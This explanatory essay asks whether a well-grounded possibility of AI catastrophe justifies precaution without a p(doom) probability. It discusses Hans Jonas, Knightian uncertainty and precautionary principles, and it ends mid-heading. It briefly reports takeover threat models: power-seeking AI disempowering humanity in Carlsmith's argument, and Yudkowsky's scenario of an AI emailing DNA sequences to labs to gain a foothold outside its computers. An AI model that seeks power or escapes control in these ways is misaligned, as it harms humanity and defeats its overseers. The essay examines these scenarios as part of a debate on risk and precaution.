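# Is a serious possibility of AI catastrophe enough for precaution, or is a probability needed?

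## What does it mean to act on a possibility instead of a probability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) might one day cause a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. People who take that prospect seriously disagree about what we need to know before acting on it. Some want a probability, because a one-in-ten chance would justify great sacrifices and a one-in-a-billion chance would justify hardly any. Others think the number matters much less. They hold that once there are good grounds to believe a technology could destroy humanity, we should act without waiting for a probability.

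"Catastrophe" here means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. It excludes other real harms of AI, such as voice-cloning fraud and biased loan decisions. In debates about AI, p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though speakers differ over which event they mean and by what date. Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-American philosopher, gave a classic defence of acting on the possibility. He held that a well-grounded possibility of humanity's destruction is reason enough to hold back.

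The disagreement reached a wide public in 2023. In *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2023) described executives and safety researchers offering p(doom) predictions for months. That May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. The statement gave no probability, and Eisikovits gave none in reply. He called the scenarios science fiction because the AI applications of the day executed specific tasks and lacked autonomous access to enough critical infrastructure to do such damage. Such claims about current systems date quickly, but the exchange shows that both sides could argue over whether the danger was real enough to count without using a percentage.

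### Possible in what sense?

An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is logically possible for a house to turn into a swan, but not for it to be both empty and full of people. Almost every disaster that anyone can imagine is logically possible, so logical possibility gives no reason to act.

Epistemic possibility, meaning possibility relative to what someone knows, is a narrower notion. An event is epistemically possible for a person if nothing she knows rules it out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous is uncertain whether it could poison her, but she runs no risk because the species has no poison. Poisoning is epistemically possible for her but not for a zoologist, and reading a field guide would remove the possibility for her without changing the snake.

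This makes epistemic possibility an awkward basis for precaution. The less people know about a technology, the more disasters they cannot rule out, so a rule of acting on every such disaster would require the most precaution for the technologies they understand least. Arguments of this sort are common, and *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, an essay on nanotechnology, examines them as "mere possibility arguments", which appeal to the bare possibility of some good or bad future development.

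A possibility is "well-grounded" in Jonas's sense only if there are positive grounds for it. Suppose a woman comes home at night. She can never rule out a burglar in the kitchen, but that is a mere possibility. If she finds the back window broken and mud on the floor, she has positive grounds and the possibility becomes serious, though she still has no probability. She would probably call the police anyway, and few people would tell her to estimate the local burglary rate first. For a technology, positive grounds consist of a described mechanism by which the harm could happen and evidence for the steps in it.

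### Two things that "probability" can mean

A frequency is a count of how often something happened, such as how many of the houses of a certain type in a certain region burned down last year. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who knows the frequency of house fires will usually adopt it as her credence that her own house will burn down. But a person can also have a credence about something when there is nothing to count. A p(doom) figure is a credence of this kind, because AI has never caused human extinction and no one can gather a sample of civilisations that built advanced AI and see how many survived.

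A credence can rest on excellent evidence or on almost none, and it is impossible to tell which from the number alone. Two people may both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, one after years of work on the question and the other because the figure seems suitably modest.

At least one philosopher of precaution, David Resnik, denies that a serious possibility is just a probability above some low level. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, he wants precaution against plausible threats, and he judges plausibility by such things as a hypothesis's coherence, its explanatory power and its analogy with known cases. A threat can do well on these criteria and still strike people as all but impossible in practice, because plausibility in this sense describes the quality of the case for a threat rather than how strongly to expect it. Plausibility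 and probability mostly rise and fall together, as in the burglar example, but someone who wants to act on possibilities needs to distinguish them. Otherwise the position is a p(doom) rule with a low threshold, and the only dispute is where to set the threshold.

### What a probability is good for

The usual way to use probabilities in a decision is to calculate the expected value of each act, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

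Suppose a house worth $300,000 is in a district where one house in a thousand burns down each year, and a policy that covers the full loss costs $450 a year. Without insurance, the owner's expected loss is 0.001 × $300,000, or $300 a year. The policy replaces that risk with a certain loss of $450, so the owner who buys it loses more money on average. The premium has to exceed the expected loss because the insurer must cover its own costs out of the difference.

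Most homeowners buy fire insurance even though it costs more than their expected financial loss. Expected value can account for this choice, because losing a home harms a family more than many small payments that add up to the same amount. If an owner counts the fire as being as bad as losing $600,000 in small amounts, her expected loss without insurance rises to $600, which is more than the policy costs. She can give ruin this extra weight, but she still has to estimate how bad it would be and how likely it is.

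She also doesn't need to know the likelihood precisely. The policy is worth its price whenever the chance of fire exceeds 450 ÷ 600,000, or about one in 1,300, so any estimate clearly above or below that is enough. But if all she knows is that the chance is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, her expected loss is between $60 and $6,000, and she can't use the calculation to decide whether to buy.

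According to *Three conceptions of risk*, the standard account defines risk as probability times severity, which builds in expected value. The paper also considers two recent rivals that don't use probability. One measures a risk by modal closeness, roughly how little the world would have to change for the bad event to happen. The other uses normalcy, roughly how well the event would fit the normal course of things. Either would suit someone who distrusts p(doom) figures. The paper rejects both as guides to decision, arguing that they handle uncertainty and change badly, and most decisions involve both.

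Insurance also appears in arguments on the other side. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner names it as an everyday example of precaution that already seems justified on its own. Many buyers have never looked up a fire statistic, but they know that houses burn and that they could not bear the loss. Still, the comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. Insurers do look up the statistics, because they could not set a price otherwise. And insurance pays for a new house after a fire, whereas nothing could compensate humanity for extinction, so the precaution would have to prevent it.

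### Risk and uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight supplied the standard terms for distinguishing the insurer's position from a guess. He wanted to explain why firms made profits when theory predicted that perfect competition would push the price of goods down to their cost. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he traced the puzzle to the word "risk", which people used for both measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind, which he argued "is not in effect an uncertainty at all", and used "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind.

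A bakery that knows it will burn two loaves in every hundred can add their cost to the price of the rest and plan as if nothing were in doubt, even though it doesn't know which two will burn. Econlib explains that when someone can determine the probability of an outcome, others can insure against it. But there is no comparable run of cases for estimating whether people will still want the bakery's bread in twenty years, so the owner has to use judgement.

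Decision theorists have since refined the vocabulary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "risk" when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities, "uncertainty" when she knows the outcomes but has no probabilities or only partial or imprecise ones, and "ignorance" when she does not know all the outcomes. The term that best fits the AI debate is "deep uncertainty", which means that people roughly know the possible outcomes but have no reliable or agreed probabilities for them. The phrase "AI risk" is therefore a misnomer by Knight's standard, but a harmless one as long as readers do not take it to imply that someone has measured the probabilities.

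A defender of p(doom) can fairly reply that there is always a probability to work with, because anyone can state a credence about anything. Knight's distinction still holds, because he was asking whether a quantity can be measured, and a person's willingness to name a figure does not make it measurable. But the distinction is less sharp than his terms imply. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that almost all decisions are made under uncertainty, and that people who treat a case as one of known probabilities have chosen to simplify it. For instance, experts may give exact probabilities for the effects of low-dose radiation, but experts have been wrong before, and a rational decision-maker allows for the chance that they are wrong here.

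If that is right, the absence of fully known probabilities cannot by itself justify a special rule for AI, since it would justify one for nearly everything. AI catastrophe differs in how hard its probability is to measure. The fire estimate is based on thousands of fires, while a p(doom) figure is based on arguments, analogies with other technologies and observations of systems that cannot yet cause a catastrophe.

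### The parts of a precautionary rule

A precautionary principle is a rule that calls for protective action before science has proved a danger. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson proposed that its many versions share a structure, which Turner and Hartzell (2004) set out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. Each version has a damage condition, which describes the harm; a knowledge condition, which sets how well supported the link between the activity and the harm must be; and a remedy, which can range from researching alternatives to stopping the activity completely. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, write this as a conditional in which the remedy follows if the damage and knowledge conditions are both satisfied. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* reports that the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst found much the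 same "tripod" in international environmental law.

Different fillings produce very different rules:

| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government white paper (1990) | Costlier damage later, or irreversible effects | "Good grounds for judging" that these may follow | Prompt action, at comparatively low cost where the aim is to avoid costlier damage |
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, short of full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
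| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if science has not fully established some causal links | Precautionary measures |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | Mere epistemic possibility | The proposed precaution |

The Rio wording is weaker than it looks. Turner and Hartzell point out that a government can comply while doing nothing, as long as it does not cite scientific uncertainty as its reason. Steel notes that critics call such weak versions trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The person who asks for a p(doom) is not demanding certainty about AI either. She would act on 10 per cent, perhaps on one per cent, so reminding her that proof is unnecessary does not address her demand for a probability.

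She disagrees with Jonas's followers about the knowledge condition. One side requires the probability of catastrophe to exceed a certain level, while the other requires positive grounds for thinking that catastrophe could happen. They have little to argue about on the damage condition, since extinction is bad enough for any version in the table. They may well differ over remedies. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four: abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, limiting it and repairing it afterwards. Only repair is useless against extinction. But someone could hold either view of the knowledge condition and want a complete halt, or merely more safety research. The Center for AI Safety's sentence named a harm and a remedy but covered the knowledge condition only with the word "risk", so people with quite different views of what the evidence had to establish could sign it.

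The probability version of the precautionary rule sets a minimum probability that is easy to state, but under deep uncertainty nobody can show whether the risk from AI reaches it. The possibility version faces what Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. If the slightest indication of harm counts as a threat, every risky activity poses one. If a threat requires some preliminary evidence, someone must decide how much, and requiring too much makes the rule useless in the uncertain cases it was meant for.

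Carter and Peterson add a complication for both camps by distinguishing the content of a claim about danger from the strength of the grounds for it. Someone might know for certain that one activity has a modest chance of destroying a salmon species, and have only a weakly justified belief that another has a much larger chance. Neither the size of the probability nor the quality of the grounds settles which activity deserves the tighter restriction, so a single figure for "strength of evidence" leaves something out. A bare p(doom) figure omits how well justified the estimate is. A claim that the grounds are good is also incomplete unless it specifies what they support, such as that catastrophe is conceivable with present methods or that it is their likely result.

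Many people feel that the worse the harm, the less evidence precaution should need. Carter and Peterson find this idea attractive but troublesome, because the parties often disagree about how bad the harm is. An environmental regulator may rate the loss of an Alaskan salmon species as severe while a construction company does not, and each will then set a different standard of evidence. This objection largely doesn't apply to human extinction, which would harm the company along with everyone else. But if the standard keeps falling as the harm grows, the greatest harm needs almost no evidence, and the rule becomes Manson's catastrophe principle. Manson rejected that principle because the precaution might also, for all anyone knows, end in disaster. Anyone who wants to act on a serious possibility of AI catastrophe therefore has to explain why the standard stops falling before that point.

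## What did Hans Jonas claim about possible catastrophe?

Jonas proposed a rule for cases in which the possible harm is as great as it could be and nobody can say how likely it is. He set it out in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He had nuclear war, ecological ruin and genetic engineering in mind, so any application to AI comes from later writers.

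Jonas thought that older moral theories could not deal with such dangers. In an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that they all took the human condition as fixed and assumed that people's actions, and so their responsibilities, did not reach far. Immanuel Kant, for instance, told people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Jonas objected that a generation could consistently want everyone to follow a principle that ruins its descendants. His own imperative requires the effects of our actions to be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life" on earth. Because that life must be "genuine", a humanity that lived on forever in a degraded form would also be a catastrophe by this standard. In an excerpt from the German edition, reproduced in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, Jonas says that ethics should protect the integrity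 of human nature as well as physical survival.

### What we can learn from an imagined disaster

Jonas starts his second chapter from the gap between what we can predict in the short term and in the long term. An engineer who builds a dam can predict how much power it will produce next year, but not how it will have changed the valley and its people a century from now. Short-range forecasts are reliable enough for companies and governments to run technical projects. An ethics of the future needs long-range forecasts, and Jonas gives several reasons why these will never be reliable. The combined effects of technology on society and the biosphere are too complex to calculate, even with computers. People can always surprise us. Nobody can foresee an invention in detail without already having invented it. Long-range prediction would also take more science than the technology itself does, and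 the technology already uses the best science available.

Even so, Jonas thinks we can learn from a disaster that we only imagine. He calls his method the heuristics of fear (a heuristic is an aid to discovery). It relies on people recognising what is bad more easily than what is good. Few would think of praising health if they had never seen illness, or peace if they knew nothing of war. Moral philosophers should therefore consult our fears before our wishes to find out what we value.

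Jonas gives Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as an example. Huxley describes a society that breeds people for their jobs and keeps them content with drugs. A reader who recoils from it, even though its citizens are happy, discovers that she wants something besides happiness for her descendants. The novel is no evidence that such a society is coming, but she would learn as much from it if the chance were one in a billion, because the society only has to be possible.

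Jonas derives two duties from the method. People must imagine the remote effects of what they do, because they are unlikely to think of an unprecedented disaster without trying. They must also let themselves be moved by what they imagine. Thomas Hobbes could base his political theory on the fear of violent death because everyone feels that fear without trying. Nobody naturally feels the same dread for strangers who will live in three hundred years, so people have to cultivate it. Jonas distinguishes this fear from panic because people adopt it deliberately, as a result of thinking about the future.

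Jonas accepts that what people fear most need not be what most deserves fear, and he calls the heuristics of fear a useful first word in the search for the good, but not the last. So pointing out that many people fear flying more than driving would not refute him. Such errors matter only when fear is supposed to guide policy, and Jonas knew he needed a further argument for that.

### From uncertainty to a rule

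The forecasts that reveal our values are too uncertain for a government to base its decisions on. People normally want considerable certainty before they give up a near and definite benefit to avoid a remote harm to someone else. Jonas grants that, in the cases that matter, the harm is so much larger than the benefit that its size should make up for many differences in certainty. A defender of expected value could agree with him up to this point.

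But Jonas doubts that this will be enough in practice. If a disaster is "merely possible", other outcomes are possible too, perhaps equally so, and people can choose whichever forecast suits their interests. They can also say that we know too little to sacrifice the known for the unknown, and that there will be time to correct course once the effects appear. Either way, people may not apply the principles they discovered through fear until it is too late.

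Jonas responds to this uncertainty with a rule. Stated "primitively", as he puts it, the rule is that we should give the prophecy of doom more hearing than the prophecy of bliss (p. 70 of the 1984 edition, quoted in German in the University of Vienna sheet). Under this rule, when experts disagree about whether a technology will save or destroy us, and nobody can settle the question, we should act on the warning.

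The rule applies only to matters of apocalyptic magnitude. In private life, Jonas recommends almost the opposite. He thinks that a person who let every remote hope and fear influence her daily choices would get nothing done, and that effective virtue requires not brooding over the unknown. Quoting the rule against a new food additive or a faster train therefore misapplies it.

### Why the warning should prevail

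Part of Jonas's argument is that an experiment with unknown results is like an archer's shot, which can miss in countless ways but hit the target in only one. He thinks we can accept many misses for the sake of an occasional hit in small matters, but none in matters that affect the whole human enterprise. He contrasts technology with evolution, which survives innumerable errors because it proceeds by tiny steps and never risks everything at once. Technology compresses those steps into a few huge ones, leaving no time to correct mistakes.

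This is the weakest of his reasons. Engineers aim, test and adjust, so their failures are not random, and most of the ways a project can fail are harmless. Evolution is a doubtful model of safety, since most species have died out. Life as a whole survived their loss, but humanity is a single species and could be lost the same way. The argument is also odd for a philosopher who wants to do without probabilities, because it is an estimate of how often large experiments go wrong. The strongest version of the argument is the narrower claim that trial and error works only if someone survives the error.

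Jonas also answers those who expect to correct technical developments later. He argues that people start a development for some near-term goal, but it then gains its own momentum and goes beyond what they wanted. He writes that we are free to take the first step but become slaves at the second and every later step. Theis (2019), writing on Jonas, attributes this momentum to competition, population growth, the vision of an ever better life, and the exercise of power and control. Each innovation also spreads quickly around the world, so a country can't easily withdraw on its own later.

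The momentum argument doesn't depend on any estimate of how likely a disaster is. Suppose two teams of experts disagree about a technology, but both expect decisive evidence within twenty years. If people could still abandon the technology then, it would be reasonable to go ahead and watch. If whole industries and armies rely on it by then, the evidence will come too late to be of much use. The word "slaves" is an exaggeration, and Jonas himself says only that corrections become harder and the freedom to make them shrinks. But the argument shows why the beginning of a development deserves the closest attention. How much it proves in a given case depends on how hard that technology would be to reverse.

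His remaining reason is the value of what we might lose. Jonas argues that evolution has given humans the capacity to judge what is true and good, and that people who want to gamble with human nature to improve it rely on that capacity. If they think what evolution produced is too poor to keep, they have no reason to trust their own judgement, which evolution also produced. If they do trust their judgement, they admit that what evolution produced is good enough to preserve. Someone in utter misery may reasonably risk everything on a change because he has little to lose, but Jonas thinks humanity is not in that position.

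Jonas concludes that we have something infinite to lose and only finite things to gain, so there is nothing to weigh. This is far from expected-value reasoning, and Jonas himself noticed its resemblance to Pascal's wager. A reader who does not believe in infinite values can still accept part of the argument. Every later improvement depends on the survival of people who can judge and choose, so a failed gamble with their survival destroys the prospects of those seeking improvement along with everyone else's.

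### What may we stake?

Jonas traces the rule to a more general principle about gambling. Every action is partly a wager, because no one fully controls its results, so he asks what a person may put at stake.

Strictly, we should risk only what is ours, but nobody could live by that standard. A woman who drives to work puts pedestrians at risk, and if she stays at home, her patients or pupils may suffer. Jonas counts doing nothing as an action too. Everyone who acts has to accept some guilt towards others, including guilt they can foresee.

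Jonas thinks that staking everything other people have can be justified only to avert the greatest evil on their behalf. The clearest case is a government that leads its people into war because an invader means to exterminate them. It risks every life in the country in order to save those lives. The same government could not justify that risk by the prospect of making its people twice as rich. People can live decently without the greatest good, so a leader who gambles all they have to obtain it exposes them to ruin for something they could do without.

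Jonas uses this asymmetry against the great ventures of technology. He writes that we undertake them to improve continually on what we have achieved, and in the most ambitious case to bring about an earthly paradise, rather than to save what exists or remedy what is unbearable (page 79 of the German edition, according to the University of Vienna sheet). The exception for averting the greatest evil therefore doesn't cover them. This description is too sweeping, since people developed vaccines to remedy something unbearable. But a vaccine programme doesn't normally risk humanity's existence, so the example weakens Jonas's description of technology more than his limit on gambling.

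Jonas ends his argument by turning the limit into a prohibition on ever staking the existence of humanity, or the essence that makes human life genuine. His reason is that humanity has no right to suicide, whatever we think of an individual's right to end her own life. He bases this on a duty that there should be human beings at all, which he calls the first imperative. Because the duty is unconditional, the consent of everyone now alive could not cancel it.

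This duty is the most contested part of his theory. Jonas derives it from a metaphysics in which living nature has purposes and these purposes have value in themselves. Bertrand Guillaume, who is sympathetic to Jonas, judges in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019) that he never quite showed such a rational metaphysics to be possible. The case against staking humanity doesn't depend on all of this metaphysics. Almost everyone agrees that a few people may not gamble with the lives of billions who have not consented, and most would extend some protection to the people who would otherwise be born. These beliefs support a very strong presumption against such gambles, but not Jonas's "never", which would hold even if the alternative were terrible.

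### Treating the doubtful as certain

The ban still has to apply to dangers that may not be real. Jonas argues that when a disaster of the gravest kind is possible but doubtful, we should treat it as certain when deciding what to do. This reverses the method of René Descartes, who sought knowledge beyond all doubt by treating whatever he could doubt as if it were false.

Jonas asks us to act on a serious possibility of doom as we would if doom were certain, without holding the false belief that it is certain. A hunter does the same when he sees something move in a thicket and has reason to think that it may be a child. He holds his fire, as he would if he knew that a child was there, even if he thinks it is probably a deer.

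This is why Jonas doesn't need a p(doom). Once a danger qualifies, someone who puts its probability at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 60 per cent should make the same decision, so they don't have to settle their disagreement first.

The hunter's choice is easy, however, because he loses only a deer by waiting. If a bear in the thicket were attacking his companion, waiting could also cost a life, and he would have to consider how likely each death was. Similarly, Jonas's rule works best when one option carries a grave danger and the other doesn't. It is little help to a government that faces two well-grounded dangers and can deal with only one, because the government would have to treat both as certain and so couldn't use their likelihoods to choose between them.

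### Did Jonas think that a mere possibility was enough?

Commentators often say that Jonas thought the mere possibility of catastrophe was enough to justify precaution. Guillaume, for example, writes that in Jonas's ethics probability is not decisive and "the perspective of what is merely possible becomes sufficient". Jonas gave them some reason to read him this way, since he calls his own long-range projections merely possible and says that knowledge of possibilities is perfectly sufficient.

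But in that passage, the possibility of catastrophe is enough for discovering principles. Huxley's novel can help us discover them, and Jonas says explicitly that its purpose is to illustrate rather than to prove. When he turns to what we should do, he says the duty to be watchful at the beginning of a development requires us to give possibilities of disaster priority over hopes, provided they are "serious and sufficiently founded", as the Spanish edition puts it, and not mere pessimistic fantasies. A few pages later he again requires the forecast of catastrophe to be sufficiently evident before it outweighs the hopeful one.

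By "merely possible", Jonas means that no one has shown the disaster to be probable. There can still be good grounds for taking it seriously, as there are for suspecting a burglary when the back window is broken. It is therefore unfair to say that his rule for action rests on "mere possibility" if that means anything we cannot rule out.

In the same sentence, Jonas makes the bolder claim that the possible disaster takes priority even when the hopes are at least as well founded. Suppose the case that a technology would end poverty is exactly as good as the case that it would end humanity. Someone calculating expected value would then compare the sizes of the two outcomes. Jonas thinks no such comparison is needed, because even a well-founded hope does not entitle anyone to risk humanity.

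The condition also keeps his rule from becoming Manson's catastrophe principle, which would count against the precaution as well as the technology. Jonas doesn't state this reason for the condition, and he gives no test for telling a founded possibility from a fantasy. This is a serious gap because, although he has removed the dispute about probabilities, the same people can now disagree just as much about whether a possibility has sufficient grounds.

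### Jonas and the precautionary principle

According to Dinneen (*Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, 2014), scholars generally accept that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, although he never mentions it. Guillaume points out that Jonas uses the word *Vorsicht* (caution) rather than *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the German legal term for the principle.

Guillaume thinks Jonas's position and the legal precautionary principle are further apart than the usual story implies. The legal principle is for managing certain environmental risks. Government measures under it are provisional, adjusted as knowledge improves and balanced against other interests, including economic ones. Jonas states an absolute obligation towards the future and doesn't expect science ever to remove the uncertainty. Guillaume considers the legal principle too weak for present environmental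 dangers because it is still based on the assumption that humanity can master nature with somewhat better management.

Provisional precaution is supposed to allow a regulator to change course. A regulator might suspend a pesticide because it may kill bees, then allow limited use because trials indicate that the danger is small and farmers are losing their crops. Jonas would not accept the same reasoning if the danger were the end of humanity. He would keep the ban even if the estimated probability fell, and however large the losses it caused.

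Still, the contrast is less complete than Guillaume makes it. The duty not to put humanity at stake is fixed, but the judgement that a particular technology does so depends on evidence, because Jonas admits only founded possibilities. If researchers discovered that the supposed mechanism of disaster could not work, the possibility would no longer be founded and the objection to the technology would lapse. Evidence about whether a disaster could happen therefore matters under his rule, even though estimates of its likelihood do not.

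His critics have worried more about politics. In the later chapters, Jonas considers whether a benevolent tyranny, or even a "noble lie" like Plato's, might be necessary to make people accept austerity. Dinneen reports that these passages have led to accusations of eco-authoritarianism. Dinneen replies that the passages are themselves exercises in the heuristics of fear, in which Jonas describes a future tyranny so that citizens will restrain themselves now, while they can still do so freely. This reading is plausible, but it makes warnings harder to rely on. If an author may describe a frightening future for its effect on the audience, the audience needs some other way to find out whether he has good grounds for the warning.

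### Warnings that hope to be wrong

Jonas wanted people to believe his warnings and so prevent the disasters he foretold. The abstract of his chapter *The Heuristics of Fear* describes him as hoping to become "a Cassandra in reverse", after the figure in Greek myth who foretold disasters truly but was not believed. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes him as saying that the prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", and that it would be most unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things turned out well.

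Jonas is right that a good outcome doesn't discredit a warning that people heeded, but it doesn't vindicate the warning either. If a society bans a technology and survives, the ban may have saved it or may have been pointless, and we can't tell which from its survival alone. Defenders of a precaution therefore have to justify it without relying on what happened later.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy developed Jonas's idea in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), the source of the phrase "enlightened doomsaying". Dupuy thinks uncertainty is often not the main obstacle to prevention. People may know that a catastrophe is coming and still be unable to believe it until it has happened, in which case more research will not lead them to act. He proposes that we think of the catastrophe as already fixed in our future, so that the thought drives us to prevent it.

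Dupuy's proposal looks self-defeating, since the supposedly fixed future never arrives if prevention succeeds. He tries to escape the paradox by leaving that future slightly indeterminate. His model is nuclear deterrence, in which leaders hold back because they see a war ahead that an accident could start at any time. Jonas's rule requires less, because a person can decide as if the disaster were certain while believing only that it is possible, without adopting a new view of time. But people who accept the rule may still fail to act on it, a problem that Dupuy addresses and the rule does not.

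### Applying the rule to AI

In *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, the Brazilian philosopher Fernando Henriques (2025) uses Jonas to argue for stopping the development of advanced AI. He defends Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Time* magazine he demanded an indefinite worldwide halt, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that violated it.

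Yudkowsky fears that developers will build an AI more intelligent than humans before they know how to make it care about human interests. Henriques illustrates the problem with a machine that is told to make toothpicks and destroys every tree on earth to do it. He says the danger is only possible, but under Jonas's rule that is already reason to pause. He adds that if the critics of AI are right and nobody pauses, everyone dies, whereas if the enthusiasts are right and the world pauses anyway, it loses only some technical progress and some competition.

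Jonas would recognise the conclusion, but it depends on his requirement of sufficient grounds, which Henriques never mentions. Henriques also says openly that he lacks the competence to defend Yudkowsky's technical case. Without the requirement, the comparison of errors would justify bans based on far-fetched claims. If someone claimed that a new radio transmitter would attract hostile aliens, we would have to leave it off, since a needless ban would lose us only a transmitter. Yudkowsky, by contrast, describes a mechanism, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and so gains a foothold outside its computers. A follower of Jonas has to decide whether this and similar accounts amount to sufficient grounds, but Henriques assumes that they do.

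Yudkowsky doesn't need Jonas's rule to argue for a halt. He wrote that the most likely result of building such a system under anything like current conditions was the death of everyone on earth, and he expressly denied that he meant a remote chance. Anyone who agrees with him has sufficient reason to stop under any theory of decision. The rule matters for people who find his argument respectable but unproven, because it lets them support a halt without sharing his confidence.

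Henriques wants to restrain new technologies until we have enough data to dismiss the bad forecasts. Jonas believed that long-range forecasts would always remain uncertain, so a halt that lasts until the uncertainty is gone might never end. It would then do much more harm than Henriques allows, including the loss of any cures that AI might have helped to find. Jonas would probably accept that loss, because in his view curing diseases, however valuable, does not justify staking humanity. This ban runs into difficulty only if someone shows that humanity needs advanced AI to survive some other well-grounded danger. Going ahead and holding back would then both put humanity at stake, so the ban would not help us choose between them.

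Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity's existence also applies to measures meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. An air strike on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war, and how that might happen is at least as well understood as any route to an AI catastrophe. A follower of Jonas could support a treaty to halt AI, with inspections and limits on computing power, but would have to reject any means of enforcing it that carried a serious possibility of destroying humanity.

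## What do p(doom) figures measure, and how far can they be trusted?

Under Jonas's rule, people can act without agreeing on a probability, but most participants in the AI debate offer one anyway. Their figures measure how strongly they expect a catastrophe, and are evidence about the danger itself only if their judgement is good. A patient learns something when a doctor calls a lump "probably harmless", because doctors have seen thousands of lumps and found out later which were harmless, but nobody has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophes.

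Some people choose a p(doom) that seems right to them. Others divide the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the probabilities together. Researchers also survey many people and report an average, but each answer still comes from somebody's judgement.

### Naming a number

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, said on BBC Newsnight in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He added that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). He described ways it could happen, such as engineered viruses and cyberattacks, but gave no calculation that leads from them to 10 per cent.

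Other well-known figures have much the same origin. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more and calls that number absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares our chances to a coin toss. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to below 0.01 per cent, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun.

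An outsider can't check a figure like Hinton's, because there are no steps to inspect. If he had said 3 or 30 per cent, nobody could have pointed to a mistake.

### Carlsmith's multiplication

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the steps behind its estimate of how likely people are to lose control of AI for good by 2070. Carlsmith was working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true.

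| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
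| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. He explained the probability he assigned to each premise. For example, he put the third at only 40 per cent partly because developers might train power-seeking out of their systems by selecting hard against it. He left a 35 per cent chance that the fourth was false because he expected smaller accidents to alert people first, and because companies have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

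The product is very sensitive to these inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises it to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 2 per cent. Few people could say why the third premise has a 40 per cent chance and not 50. Carlsmith got results from about 1 to 40 per cent when he tried low and high values, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10 per cent.

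Multiplying probabilities can also bias the estimate. If someone splits a story into many steps and doesn't raise each probability enough to account for the earlier steps having happened, the product will be too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tested for it by restating his argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He didn't put much weight on the agreement, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

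His total also covers only one kind of catastrophe. It leaves out people using AI to destroy or enslave others, so anyone who accepts every number in the table should have a p(doom) above 5 per cent.

The calculation is more useful for locating a disagreement than for measuring the risk. Someone who thinks the first two premises are now certain, and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers, gets 10 per cent. Someone who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can lower the third number and see how much the total falls. These two people can then see which questions to study next, which they couldn't do if they had compared only their totals.

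### Asking thousands of researchers

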